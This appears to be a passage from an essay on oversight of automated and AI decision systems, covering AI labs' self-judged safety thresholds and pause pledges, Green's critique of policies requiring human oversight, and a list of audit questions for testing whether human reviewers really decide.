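OpenAI's designations each applied to one model and left the threshold unchanged. They resemble upward overrides, although they are an ordinary use of the rule under a framework that allows precautionary safeguards. Anthropic's revision changed what the company had to do in every later case, but it was public, so outsiders could compare the two versions and object. A company that kept the pledge but always concluded that its safeguards were adequate would have been harder to criticise.

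The competition argument has some merit. A pause may increase the danger if it hands the lead to a company with worse safeguards. But a pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company has most reason to drop the pledge. The new condition is also weak if every company adopts it. If three companies are equally advanced and each promises to pause only when it has a significant lead, none of them has to pause, however dangerous their models become. Each company would also decide for itself whether it had such a lead.

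Both companies wrote their own thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests, and decided whether the models had crossed them. A flood service does much the same, but a river gauge soon shows whether its forecast was right. If a company releases an AI model with safeguards and no disaster follows, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous.

### Whether a required human makes a bad system acceptable

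Laws often address the risks of automated decisions by requiring a person to oversee them. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and argued that they have two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, as research on automation bias suggests. Second, the policies give faulty algorithms legitimacy. An agency can defend a questionable tool by saying that a person checks every case, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

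Green proposes instead that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review that justification.

Human oversight can be worth having even if it is far from perfect. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County followed most of their tool's mistaken labels but resisted some. A named reviewer also gives the person affected someone to appeal to, who can hear about a broken leg or a lost job that isn't in the data. Much of the evidence against oversight comes from reviewers with little time or little reason to disagree, and better working conditions might make them more effective.

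Suppose an algorithm gets 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong. Reviewers correct 200 of those errors and wrongly change 90 good decisions, so 890 errors remain. Removing the reviewers would hurt 110 more people. But an official who approved the algorithm because "a human checks every case" probably expected far fewer than 890 errors. I think Green is right about what should count as a reason to approve a system. The reply is a good argument for keeping reviewers in a system that is acceptable without them, or in one whose reviewers have shown in tests that they catch enough errors.

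### Questions for an auditor

An auditor who wants to know whether people really decide can start with these questions. The auditor can answer most of them from decision records and staff rules, without access to the algorithm's code.

1. Who can change the result, and in which direction? At naviHealth, coordinators could extend a stay but not end payment for it. The auditor should follow a case from the score to the final decision and note what each person may do alone.

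2. What happens just above and just below the cut-off? A large jump in approvals between two nearly identical groups means that the score is deciding, whatever the procedure says. If there is a predicted date instead of a cut-off, the auditor can look for a cluster of denials around that date.

3. What did the reviewer know that the score left out? If she saw only the score, or a summary made from the same data, she had little basis for disagreeing. The auditor should compare the time she spent on a case with the time it takes to read the file.

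4. How does her employer judge her? Any target that measures agreement with the algorithm gives her a reason to follow it. This includes targets for totals, such as days of care, that she can meet only by staying close to the prediction.

5. How many planted errors do reviewers catch? A low override rate could reflect an excellent algorithm or frightened staff, and a test with planted errors can help distinguish the two.

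6. What happened to the people who did not appeal? An independent expert could review 300 denials chosen at random from those that nobody challenged. If 30 were wrong, the error rate among unchallenged denials would be about 10%, give or take three or four percentage points. That is much more informative than a 90% reversal rate among the few who appealed.

7. Who can change the threshold, and who finds out? The auditor should ask for every past version with its date and the reasons for the change, and check whether the organisation made any change soon after the old rule became expensive to follow.

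8. Would the organisation still use the system if the reviewers caught nothing? If not, it is relying on them for safety and should be able to produce test results showing that they provide it.
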